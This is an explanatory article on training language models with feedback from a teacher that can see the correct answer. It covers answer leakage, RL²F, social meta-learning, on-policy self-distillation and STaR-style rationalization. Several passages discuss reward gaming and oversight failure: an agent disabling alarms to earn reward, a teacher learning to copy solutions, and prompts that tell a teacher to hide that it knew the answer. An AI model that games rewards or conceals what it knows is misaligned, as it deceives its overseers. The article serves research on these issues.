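# Information asymmetry in AI feedback: what happens when the model giving feedback knows the answer

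## A teacher model that knows the answer and a student that does not

Feedback under information asymmetry is a way of training language models in which a student model attempts a task and a teacher model, which can see the correct answer or other evidence about it, comments on the attempt. The student is usually the model being trained. Information that only the teacher sees is called privileged information. The teacher does not have to be more capable than the student. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, so the two models start out identical and differ only in the information they are given. Such feedback is easy to produce because many mathematics and programming problems already come with solutions or tests. However, a teacher that has the answer may simply pass it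 on, or may write comments that make sense only to a reader who also has it.

### One problem and several replies

Suppose the task is to add up the positive multiples of 3 or 5 below 100. A student model adds the sum of the multiples of 3 (1,683) to the sum of the multiples of 5 (950) and answers 2,633. This is 315 too high because the student has counted the multiples of 15 twice. The teacher model has the correct total, 2,318, in its context. It could reply "The answer is 2,318," "Subtract the sum of the multiples of 15 from your total," or "Your total includes some numbers more than once."

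"The answer is 2,318" is answer leakage, which is feedback that states the correct answer or an equivalent form of it, such as "2,633 minus 315". The advice to subtract the multiples of 15 is partial leakage, because the student still has to work out 315 but the teacher has supplied the decisive step. Feedback that leaves only a few possible answers is also partial leakage. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) gives an example from a question that asks learners to match causes with their effects. The feedback never names the correct option, but it explains the pairings so fully that only one option remains.

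The remark that some numbers appear more than once points to the mistake but leaves the student to fix it. Whether the student then reaches 2,318 depends on its feedback uptake, which is how well it uses feedback to improve its next attempt.

Researchers define leakage differently. *LeanTutor* (2026), which describes a tutoring system for mathematical proofs, sorts feedback into error identification, hints or questions, and explicit next steps. It gives the top score on leakage only to feedback that does not disclose the answer in any way. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) describes a looser audit, in which a judge model flags a reply only if it leaked confidential information that "trivially helped the student solve the problem". The advice to subtract the multiples of 15 could miss the top score in *LeanTutor* and still pass the looser audit, so leak rates from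 different papers are not directly comparable.

A subtler fault is the backward-built hint, which the teacher derives from the known answer and not from the student's mistake. For example, the teacher could look at 2,318 and write "The correct total is an even number." This is true and rules out 2,633 without stating the answer, but it gives the student no information about the double counting. The teacher can also use the known answer to diagnose the mistake. Subtracting 2,318 from 2,633 gives 315, and if the teacher recognises 315 as the sum of the multiples of 15, it has found the mistake.

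### Notation and the forms of privileged information

Let x be the task, z the privileged information and h the history of the conversation so far. The student produces an attempt

a ∼ π_S(· | x, h),

which means that a is a draw from the probability distribution over texts that the student's policy π_S (its way of choosing outputs) gives for the input x and h. The teacher then produces feedback

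f ∼ π_T(· | x, h, a, z).

The only information asymmetry is that z appears in the teacher's formula but not in the student's. A verifier, a program that checks the student's answer, gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. After a wrong attempt, a and f are added to the history h, and the student tries again until it succeeds or the conversation reaches a fixed number of turns.

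Cook and colleagues use this set-up, as does *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), though the notation differs. Both groups work at Google DeepMind, and both treat the dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of its environment. The full state here is the pair (h, z), and the student observes only h. The teacher is therefore part of the student's environment, and as long as the two communicate in words, the student can learn about z only through f.

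The simplest form of z is the final answer alone. A teacher given only 2,318 can tell that 2,633 is wrong but has to find the mistake itself. A worked solution shows the teacher where the double counting should have been removed, so it can compare the student's work with the reference step by step, though a student who takes a different valid path may then look wrong. For programming tasks, z is often the output of unit tests, small checks that run the student's code on particular inputs. Test output shows an input on which the code fails, but not why it fails. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* lists settings for most of these, ranging from no reference, through the answer alone and the full solution, to a compact report of what happened when the code ran.

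Cook and colleagues also distinguish privileged information that stays fixed through a dialogue, such as a reference solution, from privileged information that changes with the student's replies, such as verifier output on the student's latest attempt. There is no verifier output before the first attempt. Cook and colleagues allow z to be the full statement of a problem that the student has received only in part, or the knowledge that a human user brings to a conversation. When a model acts in an environment, z can be a fact about that environment. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in work that Klissarov and colleagues summarise, gave the teacher the exact location of an object that the student had to find. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this kind of training, adds a stronger model's actions, without the reasoning behind them, as another possible z.

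### How feedback reaches the student's weights

A comment in the conversation changes what the student writes next but not the student's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so the correction is lost when the conversation ends. To make the correction last, researchers reward the student for reaching the right answer after feedback, fine-tune it on corrected responses, or train it to match the informed teacher's probabilities word by word.

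The reward route uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In Cook and colleagues' version, the student has eight dialogues with a fixed teacher about the same problem, each at most four turns long. Each dialogue receives a reward based on whether the student reached a correct answer, with a discount for every extra turn. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each dialogue's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Leaving the discount aside, if two of the eight dialogues succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update raises the probability of what the student wrote in the successful dialogues and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the others. Klissarov and colleagues also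 take the reward route with their training method, RL²F.

The reward depends on the answer, not on how the student used the feedback, and the credit spreads over the whole conversation. The student earns more by thinking about the teacher's comments when they require thought, but if they contain the number 2,318, it earns just as much by repeating it. Learning to do that would be shortcut learning, which means learning a behaviour that earns reward, or matches the teacher, in training but fails when the privileged information is absent. A student that has learned to scan feedback for numbers will do well with this teacher and badly with a user who does not know the answer.

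Fine-tuning on corrected responses is closer to studying from examples. The developer collects texts that show the desired behaviour and adjusts the weights so that the student gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in them, given the tokens before it. What the student learns depends on who wrote those texts. Cook and colleagues let the student and teacher converse, discard the dialogues that end in failure, and fine-tune on the student's turns in the rest. The student then learns from text that it wrote itself without seeing z. In Choudhury and Sodhi's method, the teacher's correct actions and its reasons for them replace the student's wrong ones, so the student learns to reproduce text written by a model that could see z.

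Cook and colleagues do something similar in a preparatory stage that teaches the student to ask questions. When the student's turn is wrong, they sometimes replace it with a question. To generate the question, they show the student model its earlier attempt and the teacher's private knowledge, such as the reference solution, and prompt it for an informative query. This makes the questions useful by construction, but the model writes them already knowing what to ask about, and the student will later have to ask without that help.

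Matching the teacher's probabilities is a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. In the version that matters most here, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a model trains on its own outputs to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that sees privileged information. *VASPO* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise. In the notation used here, for an attempt a of T tokens, it is

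(1/T) Σ D( π_T(· | x, a_<t, z) ‖ π_S(· | x, a_<t) ),

where the sum runs over the positions t in the attempt, a_<t is what the student has written before position t, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Suppose the student has written that 1,683 plus 950 makes 2,633, and its next-token probabilities are 0.7 for "so", which would lead into its final answer, and 0.3 for "minus". The teacher, which is the copy that can see the worked solution, gives 0.1 to "so" and 0.9 to "minus". A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this divergence with a cap on each term. Without the cap, it comes to 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3)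 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, so training pushes the student towards "minus".

Distillation is attractive because it gives the student a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one number for a whole dialogue. But the teacher in distillation writes no feedback. The privileged information reaches the student through the teacher's probabilities, so an instruction to keep the answer quiet does not apply and a filter on the teacher's text cannot catch the leak. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) describes the general risk that the teacher's targets may depend on information the student cannot recover from the question alone. The imitation gap is what a student loses by copying such a teacher. In the example the gap may be small, since a careful student could notice the overlap between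 multiples of 3 and multiples of 5 unaided. It would be larger if the reference solution began with an unusual substitution that nothing in the question suggests. The student would then learn to make such leaps confidently without the knowledge that made them safe for the teacher.

### Origins of the idea

The term privileged information predates language models of this kind. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, observed that the teacher played no important role in machine learning at the time, and proposed that a teacher should give students the hidden information found in explanations, comments and comparisons. Vapnik had earlier called this approach learning using hidden information, and it later became known as learning using privileged information. As Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) define it, a classical learner receives pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label, while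 the new learner receives triplets (x, x∗, y). The extra item x∗ is privileged because it is available only for the training examples, not at test time. Slides by Gavrilov (2012), *SVM+*, give a medical example from the 2009 paper in which x is a patient's current symptoms, y is the outcome of a treatment after a year, and x∗ is how the symptoms developed over the first three months. A doctor choosing a treatment has only x, but records of past patients contain all three.

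The hope was faster learning, and Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, set out conditions under which it can be much faster. The learner used x∗ differently from most of what language model developers do now. In the original model, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes it, the privileged information served only to identify which examples were difficult and never entered the final decision, so a student had no way to copy it. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (2015), by Vapnik and Izmailov, added a more direct way to transfer knowledge from teacher to student, and researchers later showed that distillation is a special case of the same framework. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) accordingly classes OPSD as an instance of learning using privileged information, because the teacher sees signals in training that the student will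 not receive in use.

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, the teacher is called the overseer, and the usual worry is that it knows too little. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about this problem under the name informed oversight. Suppose an overseer rewards an agent for protecting a computer network whenever it sees no sign of an attack. The agent can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms, and an overseer that does not understand what the agent has done will reward both. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the alignment website Arbital, states the problem formally. An overseer B, which wants to maximise a utility function U, rewards an agent A for an action y with its own estimate B(y). This works if A cannot predict where B(y) differs from U(y), because A can then do no better than to maximise U itself.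 The entry mainly argues that this condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because a smarter overseer still may not know what the agent knows about its own action.

Giving the teacher the answer removes part of this problem, since the teacher no longer has to judge whether 2,633 is correct. The teacher still does not know how the student reached its answer. A student that reaches the correct answer, 2,318, through two errors that cancel out receives the full reward. A teacher given only the final answer has to find those errors in the student's written work, if the student wrote them down.

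## The view that knowing the answer makes an ordinary model a good teacher

Klissarov and colleagues take the most favourable view of this kind of training. They write that, where a program can check the answer, good feedback "does not require a superior model, but rather information asymmetry", meaning that the teacher has to know more about the task than the student but doesn't have to be a more capable model. If they are right, the same model can be both teacher and student, and a developer can turn any set of problems with known answers into practice dialogues.

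The argument is that explaining a mistake can be easier than solving the problem. To add up the multiples of 3 or 5 below 100, a model has to notice for itself that some numbers are multiples of both. A teacher that sees both the student's answer, 2,633, and the correct answer, 2,318, only has to explain the difference of 315. The advantage may be larger on harder problems, because a model that could never find a proof may still be able to follow one and see where the student's attempt departs from it. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) compares this with human teachers, who don't have to discover theorems themselves but do have to turn existing solutions into explanations that students can follow.

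This view also has a practical argument in its favor. Developers often improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a larger one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not work for the most capable models, and demonstrations written by people are expensive. A teacher that only needs the answer avoids the problem as long as someone can supply answers. Klissarov and colleagues add that when a model fails at an unusual task, some of its users probably know how to do it. The model lacks the ability to learn from them in conversation, and the informed teacher is an inexpensive substitute for such a user during training.

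### How RL²F trains a student to use feedback

Klissarov and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, or RL²F. It follows the cycle described above, in which the student attempts a problem, the verifier checks the answer, the teacher comments if it is wrong, and the student tries again. The teacher is instructed not to reveal the answer. Only a correct final answer earns a reward.

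The aim is to make the student better at learning within a dialogue. Suppose the teacher writes "Your total includes some numbers more than once," and the student subtracts the double-counted 315 in one dialogue but keeps repeating its total of 2,633 in another. The training update favours the revision, and over many problems this should strengthen a general habit of acting on criticism.

Klissarov and colleagues first tested how well four models from 2025, GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, used feedback without this training. They gave the models several rounds of informed feedback on hard problems in applied mathematics, programming, language and abstract reasoning. All four had a lot of room for improvement. A check for revealed solutions flagged only 0.3% of cases on average. On HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at almost the same accuracy,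 but GPT-5 did better over the following turns. Skill at using feedback therefore seems partly separate from skill at solving problems.

They then trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards a single attempt made without feedback, and fine-tuning on written solutions both improved the student's first answers as much as RL²F did. The RL²F student did better only in later turns, and its lead grew with each turn, which is consistent with the training having improved its use of feedback rather than its mathematical ability.

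The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a private set of harder mathematics questions. With feedback, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. Klissarov and colleagues also tested the trained model in three domains outside mathematics, again with an informed teacher. Its percentage scores were as follows.

| Test with a teacher | RL²F | Single-turn RL | No extra training |
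|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 23.56 | 20.47 | 20.47 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 37.03 | 32.77 | 33.33 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 56 | 42.35 | 42 |
| Average | 38.86 | 31.86 | 31.93 |

Single-turn training on mathematics did not help in the other domains, while RL²F raised the average by seven points. Linguini accounts for about two thirds of that gain, and the improvement on ARC-AGI was only about three points.

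A student that had only learned to pick answers out of a teacher's comments would gain nothing without the teacher. Klissarov and colleagues therefore also tested the model on ten multi-turn tasks with no teacher, including poker, Wordle, maze navigation and film recommendation. They report an average of 51.65 for RL²F, 46.54 for single-turn RL and 46.92 for the original model. The ten individual scores average about 53.5, 48.3 and 48.8, but RL²F leads by about five points either way. RL²F came first on seven tasks. More than half of its total lead over single-turn RL came from Only Connect Wall, a word-grouping puzzle on which it scored 72 against 44.75. On a code-editing task it did worse than the original model.

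These results count against the crudest form of shortcut learning. They do not show that the teacher's knowledge caused the gain, because the single-turn student had no practice at continuing after a mistake. A fairer comparison would give a second student the same number of turns but tell it only that its answer was wrong. Song and colleagues ran a similar control with Llama-3.1-8B as the student. On logic puzzles and competition mathematics, full critiques generally led to higher accuracy than feedback that stated only whether the previous answer was correct. However, their critic was Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times the student's size. The experiment is evidence that informative feedback helps, but it does not show whether an ordinary model can supply it.

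Klissarov and colleagues attribute the gain to in-context plasticity, their term for a model's readiness to change its answer when it receives new information. In one pair of transcripts, the trained and untrained versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash are asked how the solution of a differential equation behaves as x − t grows large. Both first give the wrong answer −1/(x − t). The untrained model repeats it after each of the teacher's two replies, while the trained model gives a different wrong answer and then the correct one, 1 + 1/√(x − t).

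The two students received different hints, so the comparison is not controlled. The trained student's last turn also begins by referring to a hint to reconsider solutions that tend to 1, which is the leading term of the correct answer. If the teacher did suggest that value, it gave away part of the solution, which a check for fully revealed answers could easily miss.

### Learning to predict the teacher's critiques

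The student in the main experiment still needs a teacher to tell it what went wrong. In a second stage, Klissarov and colleagues also train the student on the teacher's side of the dialogue. The teacher had access to z when it wrote each critique, but the student has to predict the critique from the question, the conversation and its own failed attempt. At test time, the model answers, criticises its answer without privileged information, and tries again.

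In the running example, the student would learn to give a high probability to "Your total includes some numbers more than once" after seeing only the question and the answer 2,633. It cannot do this reliably unless it can detect the double counting. In the notation used earlier, training minimises the average of

−log π_S(f | x, h, a), where f ∼ π_T(· | x, h, a, z).

The student's best prediction is a mixture of the critiques the teacher would write under each possible z, weighted by how likely each z is given what the student can see. If the question does not settle z, as when z is where someone has hidden an object, the student can only learn to guess. Mathematics is a favourable case for the method because the question determines the answer, so the student can in principle make up for not seeing z by reasoning better.

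Klissarov and colleagues found that training a model to predict critiques made it much better at correcting itself, and that it even outperformed a model that received feedback from a privileged teacher. They suggest that outside criticism during training keeps the model out of the loops that biased self-criticism often causes. The result supports the method but counts against the claim that information is what makes a good teacher, since the better critic at test time had no privileged information. The instruction to withhold the answer may make the privileged teacher less useful, or learning to predict critiques may also improve the student's attempts.

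Song and colleagues tested the same idea independently by adding the critique-prediction loss to ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning. They measured first attempts, made without feedback. On Knights and Knaves, a family of puzzles about who is lying, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.8% before training. Single-turn reinforcement learning raised this to 37.3%, multi-turn reinforcement learning to 35.2%, and multi-turn training with critique prediction to 88.0%. The gain from critique prediction was much smaller on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. After training on one set of competition problems, both ordinary methods reached about 52.5% and critique prediction reached 56.7%.

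The comparison also shows that a student rewarded only on dialogues can become good at repairing its answers after feedback without getting better at first attempts, which are what users see when they ask a single question. Critique prediction helps because it lets the student learn from failed attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the reward separates good attempts from bad ones about once in a hundred tries, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique.

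Song and colleagues also let the trained model criticise itself for up to five rounds. Rewarding it for self-critiques that led to correct second answers helped little on mathematics, but critique prediction clearly improved results. Most of the benefit came in the first few rounds.

### Whether a stronger teacher helps

If information matters more than ability, replacing the teacher with a stronger model should make little difference. Cook and colleagues tested this. They call their method social meta-learning, after the way children learn how to learn from other people. It is similar to RL²F, and the two papers, both from February 2026, have several researchers in common. They trained their main student, Gemma-3-12B, on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems in dialogues of at most four turns and tested it on 500 others in dialogues of up to ten.

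The trained student kept improving after the fourth turn, although its training dialogues were never longer than four turns. Because a four-turn dialogue contains more generated text than a single attempt, Cook and colleagues also gave a single-turn baseline four times as many attempts per problem. This baseline did about as well on the first turn and then fell steadily behind. Fine-tuning on successful dialogues worked less well than reinforcement learning, and including longer dialogues in the fine-tuning data made little difference.

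They then varied only the teacher at test time, using an untrained Gemma student, and stronger teachers produced more improvement. When they instead trained several students with different teachers and tested them all with the same Gemma teacher, the choice of training teacher mattered much less. A teacher no more capable than the student can therefore train it to use feedback. But the test-time result counts against the broader claim, because a more capable model still gives more useful feedback even when every teacher has access to the answer.

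*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* tests thirteen open-weight models, without extra training, as both students and teachers. In the main comparison, the teachers did not see the answers, and the worse problem-solver was the better teacher in 29% to 41% of pairs, depending on the task. Solving ability is therefore a weak guide to teaching ability. Giving the teacher the answer helped a great deal on language puzzles but much less on mathematics and programming, so knowing the answer is not enough to make a model a good teacher.

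Cetin and colleagues present the strongest evidence that a small teacher can be enough, though their teacher explains solutions and does not comment on a student's attempts. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters both the question and the solution, and trained it to write the reasoning that connects them. The reward for an explanation has two parts,

reward = r_SS − λ r_KL.

The first term, r_SS, is high when the student assigns the correct solution a high probability given the explanation. On its own, it would also reward a teacher for copying out the solution. The second term, r_KL, measures how much the teacher's word probabilities, given the solution, differ from those of a student that sees only the question and the explanation so far. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. In effect, the teacher loses reward for steps that make sense only to a reader who already knows the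 solution.

Students then trained on these explanations. With about 17,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5% on three tests of mathematics and science, against 46.6% for a student trained on edited reasoning from far larger models. A 32-billion-parameter student reached 73.2%, against 71.5%, even though it was more than four times the size of its teacher. The differences were larger with 1,000 examples. However, Cetin and colleagues had trained this teacher to explain, with a penalty for relying on information the student could not see, so it was not an ordinary model with an answer key. RL²F depends on a prompt instead of this training.

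### What the student learns to do in conversation

A student that is good at using feedback should also be useful to someone who does not have the answer. Cook and colleagues tested this on Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals a question piece by piece. On mathematics questions in this form, the model scored 62.7% untrained, 63.7% after single-turn reinforcement learning, and 69.9% after social meta-learning. All three versions scored between 92% and 94.4% when given the complete questions. The user's messages contain only parts of the question, so the student cannot have gained by searching them for a leaked solution. After social meta-learning, the model still scored 24 points lower on piecemeal questions than on complete ones.

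Training on mathematics also improved the student's use of feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. In the programming dialogues the teacher worked from test results and had no reference solution, so the student was not just learning to read one style of hint.

With social meta-learning alone, the student was slow to learn to ask questions. Cook and colleagues therefore added the preparatory stage mentioned earlier, which they call Q-priming. It replaces some of the student's wrong answers with questions written with access to the solution. They replace a wrong answer at turn t with probability 0.75^t, which is 75% at the first turn, 56% at the second and 42% at the third, so most questions come early.

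In the running example, this could produce the question "Should I count numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 only once?" The question is excellent, but a student that could think of it unaided would have little need to ask it. The reinforcement learning that follows reduces this problem, because the student then has to write its own questions, and questions that waste a turn lower its reward.

The habit persisted through this second stage. On Lost-in-Conversation, the student with Q-priming was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature attempts to answer. It also solved more Omni-MATH problems than a student whose preparatory dialogues contained no added questions.

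### Privileged information for graders

The case for an informed but ordinary model is stronger when the model only has to grade. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that developers want language models to grade answers to questions the graders cannot solve. It proposes giving the grader reference answers, rating guidelines or image descriptions that the models being graded do not receive. The grader then chooses between two responses or declares a tie.

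A choice among three verdicts carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, while a written hint can contain the entire answer. The models that Zhou and colleagues evaluated also could not revise their work after the verdict. Leakage is therefore a minor concern here, and the main question is whether the grader's extra information makes it more accurate.

Extra information improved the graders' ratings on all three of Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader picks the response that people preferred, rating guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as the larger model without guidelines. Some of this gain may come from fitting the benchmark, since Zhou and colleagues derived many of the guidelines from rated examples in the same categories the graders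 later judged. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, reference answers helped most, and both informed models agreed with the average of five human raters more closely than an individual human rater did.

On olympiad problems from MathOdyssey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank correlation with expert judgments rose from about 0.34 to 0.71 when it had the reference solution. A simple program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60. Much of the improvement could come from knowing which answer is correct, and the rest suggests the model could also judge partial progress. Zhou and colleagues based these correlations on 136 comparisons, so small differences between graders mean little.

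Privileged information did not remove every bias. On Vibe-Eval, the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors that matched a preference for longer responses fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, but the share that matched a preference for its own responses hardly changed (43.3% to 45.5%). This would be a serious weakness in a system where a model grades a copy of itself. RL²F and social meta-learning avoid this problem because a verifier decides the reward and the teacher only writes the feedback.

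Zhou and colleagues also used reference solutions to write hints, which helped much more than a verdict could. They selected mathematics problems that two Gemini models solved less than 10% of the time, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each solution into three hints that did not state the final answer. With all three hints, accuracy rose from nearly zero to more than 80%. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored more than 30 points higher than GPT-4o, which had done at least as well as the Gemini models without hints. The hints served their purpose, which was to make hard problems easier so that the problems could be used to compare models. In a training dialogue, the same hints would make it unclear how much of the work the student had done.

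### The risk of sycophancy

Klissarov and colleagues warn that training a model to respond to feedback might also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They do not test for this effect but call for further study.

In RL²F, the teacher gives feedback only after the verifier has rejected an answer, so the student is never criticized for a correct answer during training. This gives some reason to worry that the student will learn to treat any criticism as proof that its answer is wrong, which would be a mistake with human users, who sometimes object to correct answers.

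One published transcript shows what this might look like. The teacher tells the trained student that a term in its equation should not be there. The student first notes that the equation seems correct from its earlier analysis. It then considers what would have to be different for the teacher to be right, tries another scaling of the variables, and concludes that the teacher was right. The criticism was sound, and the student did well to look again, but a student with the same habit could also construct a justification for a user's mistake. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to give the trained student a confident teacher with the wrong answer and count how often the student abandons a correct solution.

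## The view that a teacher who knows the answer gives too much away

RL²F depends on a teacher that has the answer in its context and follows an instruction not to reveal it. The opposing view is that the teacher will often reveal the answer, or the step that leads to it, despite this instruction, and that much of its other advice will be based on the answer and overlook the student's mistake.

### Why a teacher reveals what it should withhold

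One likely cause is the prompt. Developers ask the teacher to be as informative as possible without giving the answer, but the answer is the most informative thing it can write. Suppose the student has narrowed the total down to 16 equally likely values. Stating the right one supplies log₂ 16, or 4 bits of information. A hint that leaves two candidates supplies 3 bits and still technically obeys the ban. A teacher that tries to follow both instructions would therefore tend to leak part of the answer. This is a conjecture based on the wording of prompts. To test it, researchers would have to keep the ban fixed and vary only how strongly the prompt asks for informative help.

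Another possible cause is that language models readily repeat text from their context. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, a user's question and a finished response, and asked it to write the reasoning that leads from one to the other. One version of the prompt told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and a harsher version added threats. Under these instructions, fewer of the response's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning, but the model's choice of each next word depended more on the response.

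To measure this dependence, Peng and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty about the next token with and without the answer. In the notation used here, for reasoning r of T tokens, the measure is

(1/T) Σ [ H(x, r_<t) − H(x, z, r_<t) ],

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities given the text in brackets. Suppose that without the answer a model gives 0.7 to "so" and 0.3 to "minus", and with the answer it gives 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits, so this position contributes 0.41. A high average means that the answer is steering the text even where none of its words appear.

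Peng and colleagues explain the result with an idea from psychology, that people who try not to think of something have to keep checking for it. The measurements show that the dependence increased, but not that this is the reason. The model was also writing reasoning for general questions rather than commenting on a student's attempt. Still, the experiment is a reason to distrust any leak check that only searches feedback for the answer's words.

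Cetin and colleagues provide more direct evidence about training. They also trained their teacher without the penalty r_KL, so that it was rewarded only for helping the student reach the solution. The teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. On a programming task about how many sheets of paper a double-sided document needs, its "explanation" repeated the reference solution, including the code. A student trained on such explanations averaged 34.1% on the three tests of mathematics and science, below the 39.2% it scored with no extra training.

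Rewarding a teacher for the student's immediate success can therefore lead it to leak the answer. The teacher in RL²F has had no such training, but general-purpose assistants may have learned a milder form of this behavior. Kadir (2026) points out in the preprint *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* that developers train assistants on judgments of completed responses, and that immediate helpfulness does not specify when a tutor should withhold an answer. It is still a conjecture that this training explains why informed teachers leak answers.

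It is also hard to distinguish a hint from a solution. Kadir treats answer leakage and partial leakage as faults only when the tutor has no permission for them, which depends on the situation. "Subtract the sum of the multiples of 15 from your total" would be acceptable if the tutor's task were to name a procedure and leave the arithmetic to the learner, but it would be a leak if the task were to point towards a subgoal and withhold the decisive calculation.

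Judges disagree about such cases even when they have a written standard. Kadir had three Gemini models rate 599 tutor replies. At least two of the models flagged 181 replies as leaks, and exactly one flagged another 211, more than a third of the total. A teacher applying a similar rule to its own writing probably faces the same difficulty, though the disagreement among judges does not prove that vagueness causes leaks.

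### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

A teacher can keep the answer out of its feedback and still reason from it. A well-known early version of this practice, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), produced training data so that a model could learn from its own step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attempt a set of problems. They kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the cycle. This loop's weakness is that the model learns nothing from the problems it fails.

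They solved this with a step they called rationalization. For each problem the model failed, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the mark and trained on the result as though the model had reasoned without help. An ordinary attempt is sampled from p(r | x), the distribution of reasoning given the problem, while a rationalization is sampled from p(r | x, z), which also conditions on the answer z. Good reasoning may be much more common in the second distribution because the answer rules out many wrong approaches.

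Rationalization often helped. After one round of training with it, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5% with rationalization and 68.8% without it. On grade-school mathematics the scores were closer, at 10.7% and 10.1%, but rationalization had supplied usable reasoning for only 0.5% of those training problems.

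The method checks only whether the reasoning ends in the correct answer, which the model already has, so bad reasoning can pass. One question asked where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The marked answer was "train station". The model wrote that an airport is where people wait for flights, then concluded that the answer was the train station. Zelikman and colleagues saw this kind of error when they included examples with marked answers in the training data, and suggest that the model had learned that the marked answer was always right.

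Developers still generate reasoning from known answers, and some now ask the model to hide that it knew the answer. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the teacher the correct option and tells it to write as if it were solving the question from scratch, with natural uncertainty and self-correction. The resulting reasoning may look like a search for the answer, even though the teacher had it from the start.

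*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test that can tell the two apart. Researchers replace the correct answer in the teacher's context with a randomly chosen wrong one and count how often the teacher's reasoning ends at that wrong answer. A teacher that works out its own answer should mostly ignore the replacement and reach it by chance in about (1 − a)/(C − 1) of cases, where a is the share of questions it solves unaided and C is the number of options per question. That is 10% for a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions. A much higher rate means that the teacher will justify whatever answer it is given. The paper concludes that a teacher that sees the correct answer reasons backwards from it.

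As an alternative to a ban, Peng and colleagues have the model first write a skeleton of the reasoning, in which each step has a label such as "planning" or "inference" and a short description without values, such as "calculate the ratio". The model then writes the full reasoning with the skeleton as a guide. The answer stays visible throughout, but all three of their measures of dependence on it fell. Models trained on this reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on reasoning written under a ban. The method suits worked solutions better than hints. In the running example, the skeleton "find the overlap and remove it" would contain no numbers but would give the student the decisive step.

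### A hint that fits the answer and misses the mistake

A second student is working on the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 100. It knows to subtract the double-counted multiples of 15, but it treats "below 100" as including 100. It adds 1,683 for the multiples of 3 and 1,050 for the multiples of 5, subtracts 315, and answers 2,418.

The teacher has a worked solution in which the only difficult step is subtracting 315. From this, it writes "Remember that some numbers are multiples of both 3 and 5." The comment is true and contains no part of the answer, so a leak check would pass it. But the student has already subtracted 315. If it follows the comment and subtracts 315 again, it gets 2,103, which is further from the correct 2,318 than its first answer was.

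A teacher that read the student's work line by line would find that the sum for the multiples of 5 is 100 too high, and could ask the student whether the problem includes 100 itself. Knowing the answer would help, because the student's total is also exactly 100 too high. The hint went wrong because the teacher looked for the most important step in the solution and never checked whether the student had missed it.

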